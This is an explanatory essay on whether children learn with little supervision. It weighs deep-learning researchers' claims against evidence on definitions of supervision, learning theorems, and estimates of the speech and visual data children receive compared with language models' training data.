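# Do Humans Learn with Little or No Supervision? The Evidence from Biological Learning

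## The claim and where it came from

Machine-learning researchers often compare their computer programs, which improve at a task by adjusting to data, with children. Many of them hold that humans and animals learn with little or no supervision. On this view, a child learns most of what it knows without being given the answers, needs much less data than a program does, and copes well with unfamiliar things. Most of the evidence on this comes from developmental psychology, neuroscience and animal experiments, but computer scientists made the claim famous, mainly to describe what their own programs lacked.

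The best-known form of the claim comes from a review article in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three pioneers of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). "Human and animal learning is largely unsupervised," they wrote, adding that people learn the structure of the world by observing it, without anyone naming every object for them. The remark appears in a short closing passage on the future of the field, and they cited no study of children or animals to support it. They complicated the claim in the next paragraph, where they described human vision as an active process in which the eye samples one spot after another to suit the task, and said they expected machines to learn from rewards where to look.

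LeCun had given a longer version earlier that year in an interview with *IEEE Spectrum*, *What can a Deep Learning system do that other machine learning systems can't do?* (2015). LeCun said that babies come to understand that the world contains objects, that it is three-dimensional, and that an object hidden behind another is still there. "You're not born with these concepts; you learn them." This claim is bolder than the one in *Nature* because it denies not only that parents supply this knowledge but also that evolution does.

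A year later, *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016), from Google DeepMind, gave the example that stuck. It opens with a child who learns the concept "giraffe" from one picture in a book, while the best deep-learning systems need "hundreds or thousands of examples". It cites no source for the giraffe example either. Its point also differs from LeCun's, which was about what babies learn without being given any names. The child with the picture book does get a name, presumably from an adult reading aloud, and is remarkable for needing only one example.

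The fullest statement of the claim came in 2021 in *Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. They wrote that humans and animals seem to acquire "massive amounts of background knowledge" about the world, mostly by watching and without a particular task in mind. They said this knowledge is why people can learn to drive with a few hours of practice.

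### Why the contrast was persuasive

In 2015, researchers usually trained image classifiers roughly as LeCun and colleagues describe. The first step was to collect a large set of pictures and label each one, say as a house, a car, a person or a pet. The network took in a picture and produced a score for every category, and a formula measured how far those scores were from the right answer. The training program then worked out whether a tiny increase in each adjustable number in the network (each "weight") would raise or lower the error, and shifted all the weights a little in the direction that lowered it. It repeated this over many small batches of pictures until the error stopped falling. LeCun and colleagues say a typical system might have hundreds of millions of weights and hundreds of millions of labelled examples.

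Supervised learning had a major success in the 2012 ImageNet competition, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. A deep network trained on about a million labelled images in 1,000 classes almost halved the error rate of its best rivals. Bengio and colleagues give much of the credit to Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators, who collected the labels. No parent labels objects for a baby on anything like this scale, so the comparison with babies embarrassed the field even as its method succeeded.

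Researchers also had a practical reason to look for ways to train neural networks with fewer labels. Labeling takes money and expert time, and labels are scarce for medical images and for languages with little written text. This reason would hold even if the claim about children were false.

Bengio and colleagues also based an argument on how much information a learner receives. A label that picks out one of *N* categories carries at most log₂(*N*) bits on average. For 1,000 categories that is about ten bits, so a million labels carry at most about ten million bits, a little over one megabyte. A reward carries similarly little information. Images, sound and video carry far more, and a learner that tries to predict the hidden parts of a video can use all of it. This is a good reason to think that a learner could learn a great deal by watching. However, much of the information in a video is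 texture and flicker, which may not be worth learning, and the calculation doesn't show whether children learn this way.

Engineers have since acted on the idea. The language models that Bengio and colleagues describe start by predicting missing words in ordinary text, and they learn a lot this way without human labels, but they need enormous amounts of text. At least for language, machines have largely closed the gap with children in how many labels they need, and they have done so by using more data. The comparison with children now depends much more on the amount of data than it did in 2015.

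The giraffe paper itself shows how much can lie behind a single example. Vinyals and colleagues built a network that classifies a new picture by comparing it with a handful of labelled ones. Its answer is a weighted vote:

ŷ = Σᵢ a(x̂, xᵢ) yᵢ

Here x̂ is the new picture, each xᵢ is one of the labelled pictures, yᵢ is its label, and a(x̂, xᵢ) is a weight that grows with the similarity of the two pictures. The network learns how to measure similarity beforehand, by training on many small problems of the same form. In one test, the researchers trained it on 1,200 handwritten characters, with 20 people's drawings of each, and on rotated copies of these. Then they gave it one drawing of each of 20 new characters and tested whether it could identify other drawings of them. It got 93.8% right, where guessing would give 5%.

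A model that recognises a new character from one labelled drawing is learning from one example as Vinyals and colleagues define it, "learning a class from a single labelled example", but it has also been trained on about 24,000 labelled drawings of other characters. That earlier training matters a good deal. The researchers tested an ordinary image classifier on five unfamiliar classes at a time, with one example of each. It scored 87.6% when the classes withheld from its training were chosen at random, and 59.8% when every breed of dog was withheld and it was tested on dogs. A child who meets a giraffe in a book has already seen many other animals and pictures, and nobody in this exchange had counted that experience.

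### The terms

The argument uses several words that sound alike and that researchers do not always use in the same way.

Supervised learning is learning from examples paired with the right answer by someone or something outside the learner, as when a father points at a bird and says "robin". When LeCun and others say that children get little supervision, they mean this narrow kind. Some of their critics use "supervision" for any signal of how well a learner is doing, and a fair part of the dispute comes from this difference.

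In unsupervised learning, the data come without labels, and the learner looks for structure in them. For example, someone who watches a garden feeder all winter may learn to tell four kinds of bird apart without knowing their names.

Self-supervised learning means predicting one part of the data from another, so that the data supply the targets. For example, a person who half knows a song can guess the next line and then hear whether the guess was right, without anyone marking it. LeCun used the word "unsupervised" in the 2015 interview. By 2020 he was using "self-supervised", and VentureBeat reported that he told a conference that most human and animal learning happens in that mode, "not a reinforcement mode".

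That second phrase refers to reinforcement learning, in which a learner works out which actions to take from the rewards or penalties that follow them. For example, a tenant with a stiff front door tries lifting the handle, then leaning on the frame, then turning the key slowly, and keeps using whatever opens it. The method can take many tries because each attempt shows the tenant only whether that movement worked, not what the correct one is.

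Imitation learning is learning to act by copying what another agent does, as when a boy learns to tie his shoes by following his sister's hands. It is quicker than trial and error because a demonstration shows the learner what to do, but it requires someone who already knows how to do it.

An inductive bias is anything in a learner that makes it prefer some generalisations to others before it has seen data. Suppose a toddler hears the word "cup" for a small blue cup with a chip in the rim. From this one example, the word could equally well apply to cups, blue things or chipped things. If the toddler then uses it for other cups, whatever their colour, the toddler has a preference that did not come from the example. It may have come from earlier learning or from the genes.

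Out-of-distribution generalisation means performing well on inputs that differ systematically from those a learner was trained on. For example, a driver who has only ever driven on the right generalises in this way when they manage to drive on the left. Much of machine learning theory assumes an easier situation, in which the test cases come from the same source as the training examples. Bengio and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic and note that AI systems tend to perform worse in the field than in the laboratory.

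### The argument, step by step

Nobody in these texts lays the reasoning out in full, but it goes something like this:

1. Children get few labels.
2. Children get little data.
3. Children get little feedback on what they do.
4. They still learn quickly, and they generalise well beyond what they have met.
5. So machines should be able to learn that way too, and researchers should build machines that do.

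The claim that children get few labels seems the safest of these, since nobody names everything a baby looks at. But how safe it is depends on what counts as a label and how much can be learned without any. The sections on what counts as supervision and on learning from exposure alone cover these questions.

Bengio and colleagues express the belief that children get little data when they remark that humans seem to generalise well "with far less experience" than machines. The belief is easy to accept if one compares the number of giraffes a child has seen with the number in a training set, but harder if one counts everything that reaches the child's eyes and ears. Three sections test it by examining how much data a child receives, what a child's sensory stream is like, and what models learn from about as much data as a child gets.

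LeCun's 2020 talk is the clearest source for the idea that feedback plays a small part in learning. He said that animals learn by observing the world and "interacting with it a little bit". But a baby who drops a spoon sees it fall, and a baby who babbles often gets a reply. The two sections on feedback, one on acting in the world and one on other people, discuss how much these responses contribute.

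The giraffe and the new driver are examples of fast, wide learning, but both show only the last stage of a long process. A learner driver has already spent about seventeen years seeing things move. LeCun and colleagues would agree, because they think this background is what makes the lessons short. A few hours at the wheel are therefore not evidence that people need little data overall. The sections on learning something new from a few examples and on the reach of human generalisation cover experiments that control what people have seen before.

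Extending the argument from children to machines requires one more assumption, that both start from roughly the same place. If babies are born with much of the work already done, a machine that starts from random weights faces a different problem from a child, and engineers should perhaps build more into it. The argument therefore depends heavily on LeCun's claim that "You're not born with these concepts." The section on what evolution supplies before learning starts examines that claim, and the final section, on what the evidence supports, returns to the conclusion about machines.

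Hernandez-Garcia called the claim "questionable" in *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020), and in 2025 and 2026 prominent researchers still disagreed about what human learning consists of and what machines should take from it. LeCun now gives action a larger role. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose a design that switches between learning by observation and learning by acting. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wants agents that learn continually on the job as animals do, according to the host's summary in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has asked why people generalise so much better than models.

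## What counts as supervision

Part of the dispute over whether children learn with little supervision is about what "supervision" means. Hernandez-Garcia argues that the methods engineers call unsupervised, semi-supervised and self-supervised are all supervised learning under other names, and that brains get plenty of supervision too. How much help children get is an empirical question, but if all learning is supervised by definition, the claim that they learn with little supervision is false whatever the evidence.

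### The case for calling it all supervised

In self-supervised learning the training targets come from the data, but a person still chooses the task. An engineer can rotate photographs and train a network to work out the angle, remove the colour and train it to put the colour back, or cut each picture up and train it to reassemble the pieces. These tasks work because the engineer knows something about pictures, for instance that most photographs have a right way up. Hernandez-Garcia says such methods could have been called "hyper-supervised", but discourages anyone from adding that term to the list. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville also use "supervised" broadly in their standard textbook, applying it even when a computer collected the targets automatically.

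LeCun accepts much of this argument. In Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), he and Ishan Misra called "unsupervised learning" an "ill-defined and misleading term" and wrote that self-supervised learning uses far more feedback signals than ordinary supervised learning does. In TechTalks' *Self-supervised learning* (2020), he described the algorithms as "really akin to supervised learning". The two sides disagree about what to call the algorithms, not how they work.

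Hernandez-Garcia also counts inductive bias as supervision. No learner can get from the cases it has seen to new ones without such a bias, so Hernandez-Garcia concludes, citing two theorems, that "purely unsupervised learning is an illusion".

### What the theorems prove

David Wolpert proved the "no free lunch" theorem in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) discusses a version in which every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right, on average across all possible yes-or-no classification problems.

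A learner has four mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous, and someone correctly tells the learner which kind three of them are. The fourth could still be either. If both possibilities are equally likely, any rule for guessing will be right in one case and wrong in the other. To do better, the learner must already assume something, such as that mushrooms that look alike are equally safe to eat.

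The learner in this example has correct labels for three mushrooms, but they don't help with the fourth. A learner needs a bias however many labels it has, so labels and biases play different roles. This is a problem for counting both as "supervision".

Wolpert's average also gives equal weight to every possible way of labelling the world, and almost all of these have no pattern. Goldblum and colleagues measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. At most about one random sequence in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, whereas real data sets can be shortened a great deal. The researchers also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images, and trained image networks on them. The networks still fitted the true labels more readily than random labels. The researchers argue that one general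 preference for simple explanations can therefore work for many subjects. If so, a learner needs a bias, but it may be a mild one, and no teacher has to supply it.

Everyone in the dispute accepts that learning needs a bias. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun's conference tutorial *Deep Learning* (2015), given the same year as their *Nature* article, lists "powerful priors" among four things that machine learning needs. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun cites the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason to think that no intelligence can be completely general.

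The other theorem is about learning without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, asked whether a learner can recover the separate factors behind what it sees, which researchers call disentanglement. Suppose a machine draws discs whose size and brightness vary independently. A disentangled description has one number for size and one for brightness. Another description uses one number that runs from small and dim to large and bright, and a second that runs from small and bright to large and dim. If the original factors z₁ and z₂ follow identical bell curves, the mixed ones are

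(z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2

and these are also independent and follow the same bell curves. A machine that worked with the mixed numbers would draw the same discs equally often.

Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such mixtures exist whenever two or more continuous factors vary independently, even if the factors don't follow bell curves. A learner that sees only the discs cannot tell which description is true. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) states that such a learner would fail even with unlimited data.

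They then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of pictures. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. The researchers could not pick out the good models without looking up the true factors, which amounts to using labels.

The proof covers a learner that receives unconnected snapshots and assumes nothing about where they came from. Locatello and colleagues say that learning the factors may still be possible in practice, because the real world has structure that a suitable bias could exploit. They also set aside cases in which the learner knows how one sample relates to the next, as in a video. A child who watches a ball roll away sees it shrink while its brightness hardly changes, which suggests that size is a separate factor, but only to a learner that expects factors to change one at a time. Hernandez-Garcia calls both results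 "purely theoretical", with limited effect on applications, because in practice people always build in biases.

### Why the wide definition says too little

The theorems establish that learners need biases, but whether to call those biases supervision is a matter of definition. The blog post *The illusion of unsupervised learning* takes a broad definition to its limit, counting the existence of data, the choice of model and evolution as supervision. Under that definition, humans do not learn with little supervision, but neither do rats or spam filters. The word no longer distinguishes a child whose parents name everything from a child whose parents name nothing, which is the difference that interests engineers who hope to do without labels.

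The wide usage also hides where the information comes from. When a mother says "heron", she tells the child something she knows and the child doesn't. When a cup breaks, the child learns something from the world that nobody had to know first. An inherited preference for looking at faces reflects which ancestors survived. Hernandez-Garcia could fairly answer that "unsupervised" also hides a source, the engineer who designed the exercise. Both usages would be less misleading if people said who or what supplied the information.

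Some critics make a factual claim about labels in the narrow sense. In *To supervise or not to supervise in AI*, Loukides (2016) sees "surprisingly little unsupervised learning" in humans. He says that adults tell toddlers "that's a car and that's a house" without noticing that they are labelling, and that peekaboo trains toddlers to understand that hidden things still exist. He gives no data on how often parents name things, but researchers can measure it.

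### The cake and the synapses

LeCun and Hinton each offered a rough calculation that favours learning from unlabelled experience and doesn't depend on the definition of supervision.

In a 2016 keynote at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, LeCun said, "If intelligence is a cake, the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning" (quoted in Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*, 2019). Supervised learning was the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. His slides, which Beatson reproduced in *Variational Autoencoders*, compared the information in each sample: a few bits for a reward, and only on some samples; 10 to 10,000 bits for a label or other human-supplied target; and millions for predicting the future frames of a video. The Turing lecture repeated the comparison five years later. LeCun's premise was that the more a machine has to predict, the larger it can usefully be.

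LeCun has since given a good reason to discount the millions of bits. He told Manyika that nobody can predict a video pixel by pixel, because so many of the details are not in the input. He now wants systems that learn an abstract summary, leaving out whatever they cannot predict, and make predictions about that summary. Such a system discards many of the bits in his original count, and nobody has measured how many useful ones remain.

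Some bits are also more useful than others. In the disc example, no number of unlabelled pictures can settle whether size is a separate factor, but a few pictures labelled with disc size might.

Hinton made his argument in answers to questions on Reddit in 2014, which a reader later collected as *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016). The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between nerve cells), and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds, which makes 100,000 synapses for every second of life. Hinton treats each synapse as a parameter, like a weight in an artificial network. He reasons that experience must supply about 100,000 "dimensions of constraint" per second to set them all, and that only the senses deliver so much. If a label carries ten bits and a synapse needs just one, a teacher would have to supply 10,000 labels every second of a person's life.

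The calculation supports its conclusion only if data must determine every connection. *Towards Machine Intelligence* (2016) makes the same assumption in its version of the argument. It calculates that the brain has room to store 100,000 bits per second and infers that the brain must take in that much from the senses. But the brain could have that capacity without filling it.

Modern neural networks give a strong reason to doubt the premise, since many have far more parameters than training examples and still do well on new cases. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains this using the example of fitting curves to points. A polynomial with powers of x up to the fifteenth can fit almost any set of points. Wilson adds a penalty that is larger for higher powers, so the fitting procedure uses them only when the data require it. If the points lie on a straight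 line, a great many of these polynomials fit them perfectly, and the penalty leads the procedure to choose the straight line. In his tests, the penalised polynomial did as well as or better than both a simple polynomial and an unpenalised fifteenth-power one, on small and large data sets alike.

He also gives a formula for how far a learner can go wrong. If its performance is an error rate, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

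R ≤ R̂ + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here R is the expected error rate on new examples, R̂ is the error rate on the training examples, n is the number of training examples, and K is the length in bits of the shortest description of what the learner has learned, taking its design as given. The formula does not include the number of connections. With a million examples and a solution that compresses to 10,000 bits, the error on new cases will almost certainly (δ = 0.01) be within about six percentage points of the training error, whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion. The formula assumes that the examples are independent, and a child's experiences aren't, so it shows how the premise can fail but not how brains learn.

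Hinton has supplied some of the evidence against the premise. In the same Reddit answers, he suggested that the noisy signals of nerve cells might help the brain cope with having thousands of times more parameters than experiences. In an interview published by AIhub, he counted each fixation of the eyes as one training example. A person makes perhaps ten billion fixations in a lifetime, which leaves at least 10,000 synapses for each. At the same ratio, a network for MNIST, a standard set of labelled handwritten digits, would have about half a billion weights. Hinton said that such a network works when trained. So having far more connections than training examples does not rule out learning from labels.

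The senses may also supply too little information to set every connection in the brain. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) assumes that useful information arrives at about 100,000 bits per second, a hundredth of the capacity of human vision. At that rate, specifying every synapse at about four bits each would take 133 years. That is longer than a lifetime, and children already talk and recognise hundreds of things by the age of five. If these figures are right, either something else sets many of the connections or their exact settings don't matter much.

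Spare connections may also speed up learning. In *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits* (2018), a mathematical analysis of model circuits, larger networks learned a fixed task faster than smaller ones, provided that the connections themselves were free of noise. This might be part of the reason brains have so many synapses.

A more modest form of Hinton's argument still holds. If children end up knowing a great deal of detail about faces, voices and places, most of it must have come through the senses or the genes, because labels are too few and contain too little information to have supplied it. But learning through the senses involves more than watching. Hinton explicitly included proprioception, the sense of where one's body is and how it is moving, and much of what children sense this way results from their own actions.

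### Hard cases

In the narrow sense, supervision means a right answer from outside the learner. In the broad sense, it means any signal of how well the learner is doing. Five ordinary cases are classified below under each sense.

| Event | Narrow sense | Broad sense | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent says "dog" while the child looks at one | Yes | Yes, if the child had a guess to check | A person who knows the word |
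| A toddler falls over | No | Yes | The child's movement and the floor |
| A child sees a dog and hears it bark | Arguable | Only if the child predicts one from the other | The world |
| A ball rolls behind a sofa and fails to come out | Arguable | Yes, if the child expected it to | The world |
| Natural selection | No | Yes, but the species gets the signal | Which ancestors survived |

A toddler's fall is the easiest case to classify, since it works like a penalty in reinforcement learning and does not show the toddler the right movement.

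The bark and the ball are harder because, in the mathematics, they look just like labelled examples. Dupoux and colleagues write self-supervised learning as a procedure G that takes a piece of experience x and splits it into an input and a target:

(x_in, x_tar) = G(x)

The learner reduces the mismatch between its output and the target in the same way whether the target is a name someone typed under a photograph or the next second of a video, but only the typed name is supervision in the narrow sense.

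In a laboratory, engineers write G, and Dupoux and colleagues list the expertise this takes as a weakness of the method, a criticism similar to Hernandez-Garcia's. Nobody writes G for a baby, so something in the baby's brain must already lead it to predict what happens next and to connect the bark with the dog. Earlier learning or evolution must have put it there, and evolution is the more likely source for the first things a baby learns.

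Hernandez-Garcia, drawing on the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, calls natural selection a supervisory signal. In the broad sense it is one, but selection changes the population, and an animal that dies young doesn't learn from it. Selection can therefore count as supervision for the species without correcting any individual child.

### Observation, action and a controller

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik classify learning mainly by what the learner does, rather than by supervision. Their System A learns from observation, by building a statistical or predictive model of what it senses. In their example, six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have become specialists in human faces. System B learns from action, by adjusting what it does according to the results. Babies learning to walk start by rolling and crawling, not by copying adults, then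 stand and wobble, and improve by trial and error. Formally, System B looks for the way of acting that maximizes expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

Each system has weaknesses that the other can repair. System A cannot choose what to look at next, and it struggles to tell causes from coincidences. System B can turn the eyes and head towards something informative, or intervene and see what changes, but on its own it needs many attempts and a clearly defined reward. System A can help by condensing sensory input and predicting the results of actions, so that the learner can plan. Its prediction errors can also act as a reward for exploring, which is roughly what curiosity is.

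A controller, System M, selects which system learns at any moment and from what input. It monitors signals such as uncertainty, the presence of a face or a direct gaze, and pain or tiredness, and it switches the learner between watching, acting and replaying memories. It does not process sights or sounds itself. Dupoux and colleagues propose that evolution fixes this controller and that it does not change during life. They concede that this may seem extreme, since people pick up new ways of learning at school, but think a fixed controller can support those too. Learning from other people has no separate system. When someone points at a thing or looks the child in the eye, System M sends what follows to System A or System B for learning.

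This scheme covers all five hard cases without requiring a definition of supervision. The fall belongs to System B, the bark and the missing ball belong to System A, and natural selection shapes System M. The parent's word reaches the learning systems because System M selects the parent as a source to attend to.

The scheme is less helpful for deciding what counts as supervision. A child may hear a parent name a dog or just see a dog in the street, and both experiences can be input to System A, although only the parent supplies a label. The authors acknowledge that the border between the systems is also blurred, since even a newborn acts by turning towards a face. They call their design a blueprint and think that fully autonomous learning systems are probably decades away.

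LeCun's position has changed somewhat since 2015, mostly on action and inheritance. In *Learning From Observation*, LeCun wrote that infants "can hardly interact with the world" and absorb their background knowledge by watching. In 2021 he and Misra still placed learning by trial and error "later in life". The 2026 paper describes children as learning and acting from birth, but still holds that young infants can do little to affect the world. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun described how eight-month-olds in high chairs "do the experiment" by throwing one toy after another to the floor and watching them fall.

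He and his co-authors now write that no natural organism starts from a randomly initialised network. This is compatible with his remark that nobody is born with the concept of an object, provided that evolution supplies the learning machinery and concepts come from experience.

Yann LeCun still thinks labels play a small part in learning, as he did in 2016. His cake analogy that year also ranked the kinds of learning by size, with reinforcement learning as the cherry. Dupoux and colleagues instead treat observation and action as two fundamental modes of learning, and do not estimate how much of a child's knowledge comes from each.

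## How much data a child receives

Two simple, well-known calculations of how much data children get give very different answers. Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford who studies how children learn language, counts the words a child hears and finds that language models receive many thousands of times more. LeCun counts the bytes that travel from a child's eyes to the brain and concludes that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data as the largest language model.

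### Counting words

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that children are exposed to between 100,000 and 1 million words of speech a month. The low figure is for children who grow up hearing little language, and the high one is a rough ceiling. At these rates, a child would receive 6 million to 60 million words by age five and 24 million to 240 million by age 20. Someone who also read two or three 100,000-word books a week for 10 to 15 years would add about 10 million words a year, so Frank estimates a total of about 400 million words for a very well-read 20-year-old.

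A language model's training data is measured in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, according to *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025). At the usual rate of about three-quarters of a word per token, that is some 11 trillion words, or between 190,000 and 1.9 million times as many as a five-year-old has heard, depending on which of Frank's bounds one uses. It is about 28,000 times as many as the well-read 20-year-old has heard and read.

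In 2023 Frank compared human language input with the training data of GPT-3 (500 billion tokens) and Chinchilla (a trillion tokens). The models received at least a thousand times as much language as literate adults and up to a hundred thousand times as much as children. The gap is probably wider for the newest models, but many developers keep the size of their training sets secret. gentic.news' *The Intelligence Gap* cites LeCun's figure of 30 trillion words for the largest training sets.

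These ratios exaggerate how much more data a model needs to learn what a five-year-old knows, because part of the model's data goes toward chemistry, tax law and other subjects that no five-year-old has studied. Frank also points out that researchers often test models on complex reasoning problems but usually give children simple tasks and a lot of help.

### How firm the speech estimates are

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives an average instead of two bounds. It pools hand-made transcripts for 42 children from two earlier studies and finds a typical rate of 1,537 words of adult speech an hour. With 12 waking hours a day, that is about 561,000 words a month, or 20 million by the age of three. At this rate, a child would need more than 1.5 million years to hear all of Llama 3's training text.

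The number of words children hear varies a lot. A child one standard deviation above or below the average hears 1.71 times more or less than the average child, so roughly two-thirds of children should have heard between 12 million and 35 million words by age three. Frank also found, using four sets of recordings from audio recorders and head-mounted cameras, that the rate at which adults talk to children hardly changed between 8 and 36 months of age.

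Other routes lead to similar totals:

- *Hart and Risley's study of American families (1995).* *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) takes from it a range of 10 million to 33 million words by age three.
- *Words per day.* *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses an estimate of 13,000 words a day, which makes 19 million in four years. Frank's average gives 27 million by the same age.
- *Utterances.* *Performance and competence intertwined* (2025) starts from 487 utterances an hour, allows for how long children sleep at each age, and reaches about 10 million utterances by age five. At three and a half to four and a half words each, that is 35 million to 45 million words.

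The agreement between these counts is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely at least partly on Hart and Risley's recordings of the same families. The 487 utterances and the 10 to 33 million words come from those recordings, and Frank's average is based on them and one other study.

Estimates of how much speech a child hears also depend on the assumptions used to calculate them. The appendix to Dupoux's *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) combines four studies that reported their results in different units. It assumes nine waking hours a day where Frank assumes 12, and that difference alone lowers the total by a quarter. It also assumes that each word lasts 400 milliseconds, so the 27 million words a child hears by age four amount to about 3,000 hours of speech.

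Estimates of how much speech a child hears depend on which sounds are counted. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, made daylong recordings of 24 children in lowland Bolivia, aged between 6 months and nearly 5 years. They first counted only speech that was near and clear. When they added overlapping talk, background talk and vocalisations that weren't language, the estimate quadrupled. Which count is right depends on how much children learn from speech addressed to someone else. The section on feedback from other people covers this.

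Estimates of how much people read vary just as much. *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarities* (2008) estimates that reading for an hour a day at 100 words a minute adds up to 40 million words, and cites another estimate of 25 million by the age of 20. Frank estimates 100 million to 150 million words for a keen reader.

This uncertainty is far too small to close the gap between children and language models. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates a deliberately unrealistic upper bound by assuming that someone talks to a child at 100 words a minute, 12 hours a day, for four years. The child would hear 105 million words, and Llama 3 was trained on about 100,000 times as many.

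A total for all words also doesn't show how often a child hears any one of them. In the 2026 paper, Frank fitted models of vocabulary growth to parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In these models, each hearing of a word adds to a running total, and the child starts to say the word when the total reaches a threshold. The models fitted the reports far better when each hearing added more as children got older than when it added the same amount at every age. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. A good fit doesn't explain why learning speeds up, and Frank analysed only reports of the words children say, which may lag behind the words they understand. Still, the child who learns "giraffe" from one picture seems to be at this later stage, having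 needed far more data to learn their first words.

### Counting bytes

LeCun's calculation exists in at least two versions. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, copied out the one that favours the child most. A large model's 10¹³ tokens come to roughly 10¹³ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. LeCun assumed that each fibre carries ten bytes a second:

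16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

The child, he concluded, had seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models. (The round numbers would suggest 100.)

At the 2026 RAISE Summit, a technology conference in Paris, he put all the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual input at about 10¹⁴ bytes each, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. His earlier figures were about ten times lower for text and ten times higher for the child. Spread over 16,000 hours, 10¹⁴ bytes is a little under two megabytes a second, or about one byte a second for each fibre instead of ten.

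The lower rate agrees well with measurements. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, placed guinea pig retinas on electrode arrays and showed them films of natural scenes. The films imitated how images move across the eye, for example when the gaze jumps, the animal moves or an object passes. The researchers played each film 60 to 100 times to separate information from noise. A cell carries information by responding differently to different moments of a film, but differences in its response to the same moment across repeats are noise. Subtracting the noise left between 6 and 13 bits a second per cell, depending on the cell's type.

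Koch and colleagues estimated that the guinea pig's optic nerve, which has about 100,000 fibres, sends about 875,000 bits a second. A human optic nerve has about ten times as many fibres. If each fibre sends data at the same rate, two human eyes send 17.5 million bits, or 2.2 megabytes, every second. Over 16,000 hours this comes to about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes, very close to LeCun's newer total.

Ten bytes a second is closer to the most a fibre could carry than to what it carries on average. Zheng and Meister (2024) calculate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that a fibre firing 50 times a second, at about two bits for each electrical pulse, would carry 100 bits a second. The guinea pig cells fired between 3 and 10 times a second on average.

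Even 10¹⁴ is probably too high as a measure of distinct information. Koch and colleagues added up the cells' signals as though they were independent, but neighbouring cells respond to overlapping patches of the scene, so their signals are partly redundant. The two eyes also see mostly the same things.

### How the total changes with the place of measurement

Visual data can be measured at several points, not only at the optic nerve. The signal passes through the cone cells at the back of the eye before it reaches the nerve, and Zheng and Meister, of Caltech, estimate that each cone can transmit about 270 bits a second. The six million cones in each eye can therefore transmit 1.6 billion bits a second. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* gives a similar total, about 5 petabytes (5 million gigabytes) a year, and describes it as a high estimate.

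The data rate falls quickly further into the brain. *The restless brain* puts the flow out of the retina at a million bits a second, roughly a tenth of what Koch and colleagues' rates imply, and the flow into the input layer of the visual cortex at about 10,000. Zheng and Meister estimate that people act on about ten bits a second. Here is what each rate would add up to over a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours.

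| Where one measures | Bits per second | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Cone cells of both eyes, at capacity (Zheng and Meister) | 3.2 billion | 23 petabytes |
| Both optic nerves, at capacity (Zheng and Meister) | 200 million | 1.4 petabytes |
| Both optic nerves, at guinea pig rates (Koch and colleagues) | 17.5 million | 130 terabytes |
| Input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 72 gigabytes |
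| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 72 megabytes |

The total falls by a factor of nearly two million, or about six orders of magnitude, between the optic nerves and behaviour, and by more than eight orders of magnitude between the cones and behaviour. The smallest total is less than the space needed to store as plain text the 27 million words the child has heard.

Whether a child has had more data than a machine depends on where the child's data is measured. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) calculates a break-even point for the largest model in Meta's first Llama family, which trained on 22.4 trillion bits. Three years of 12-hour days contain about 47 million seconds, so a three-year-old who takes in more than 474,000 bits a second has had more data than the model. The optic nerves deliver about 37 times this break-even rate, while the visual cortex receives about a fiftieth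 of the break-even rate.

Hinton's argument about synapses requires experience to supply about 100,000 bits a second. Whether it does also depends on where the input is measured. The optic nerves send far more than that, but the estimate for the visual cortex is only a tenth as much as he requires.

### Redundancy

Video contains a lot of repeated information. Uncompressed high-definition video, at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second, takes about 1.5 billion bits a second. A good-quality YouTube stream takes about 8 million, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. Compression removes more than 99% of the bits, and most viewers don't notice.

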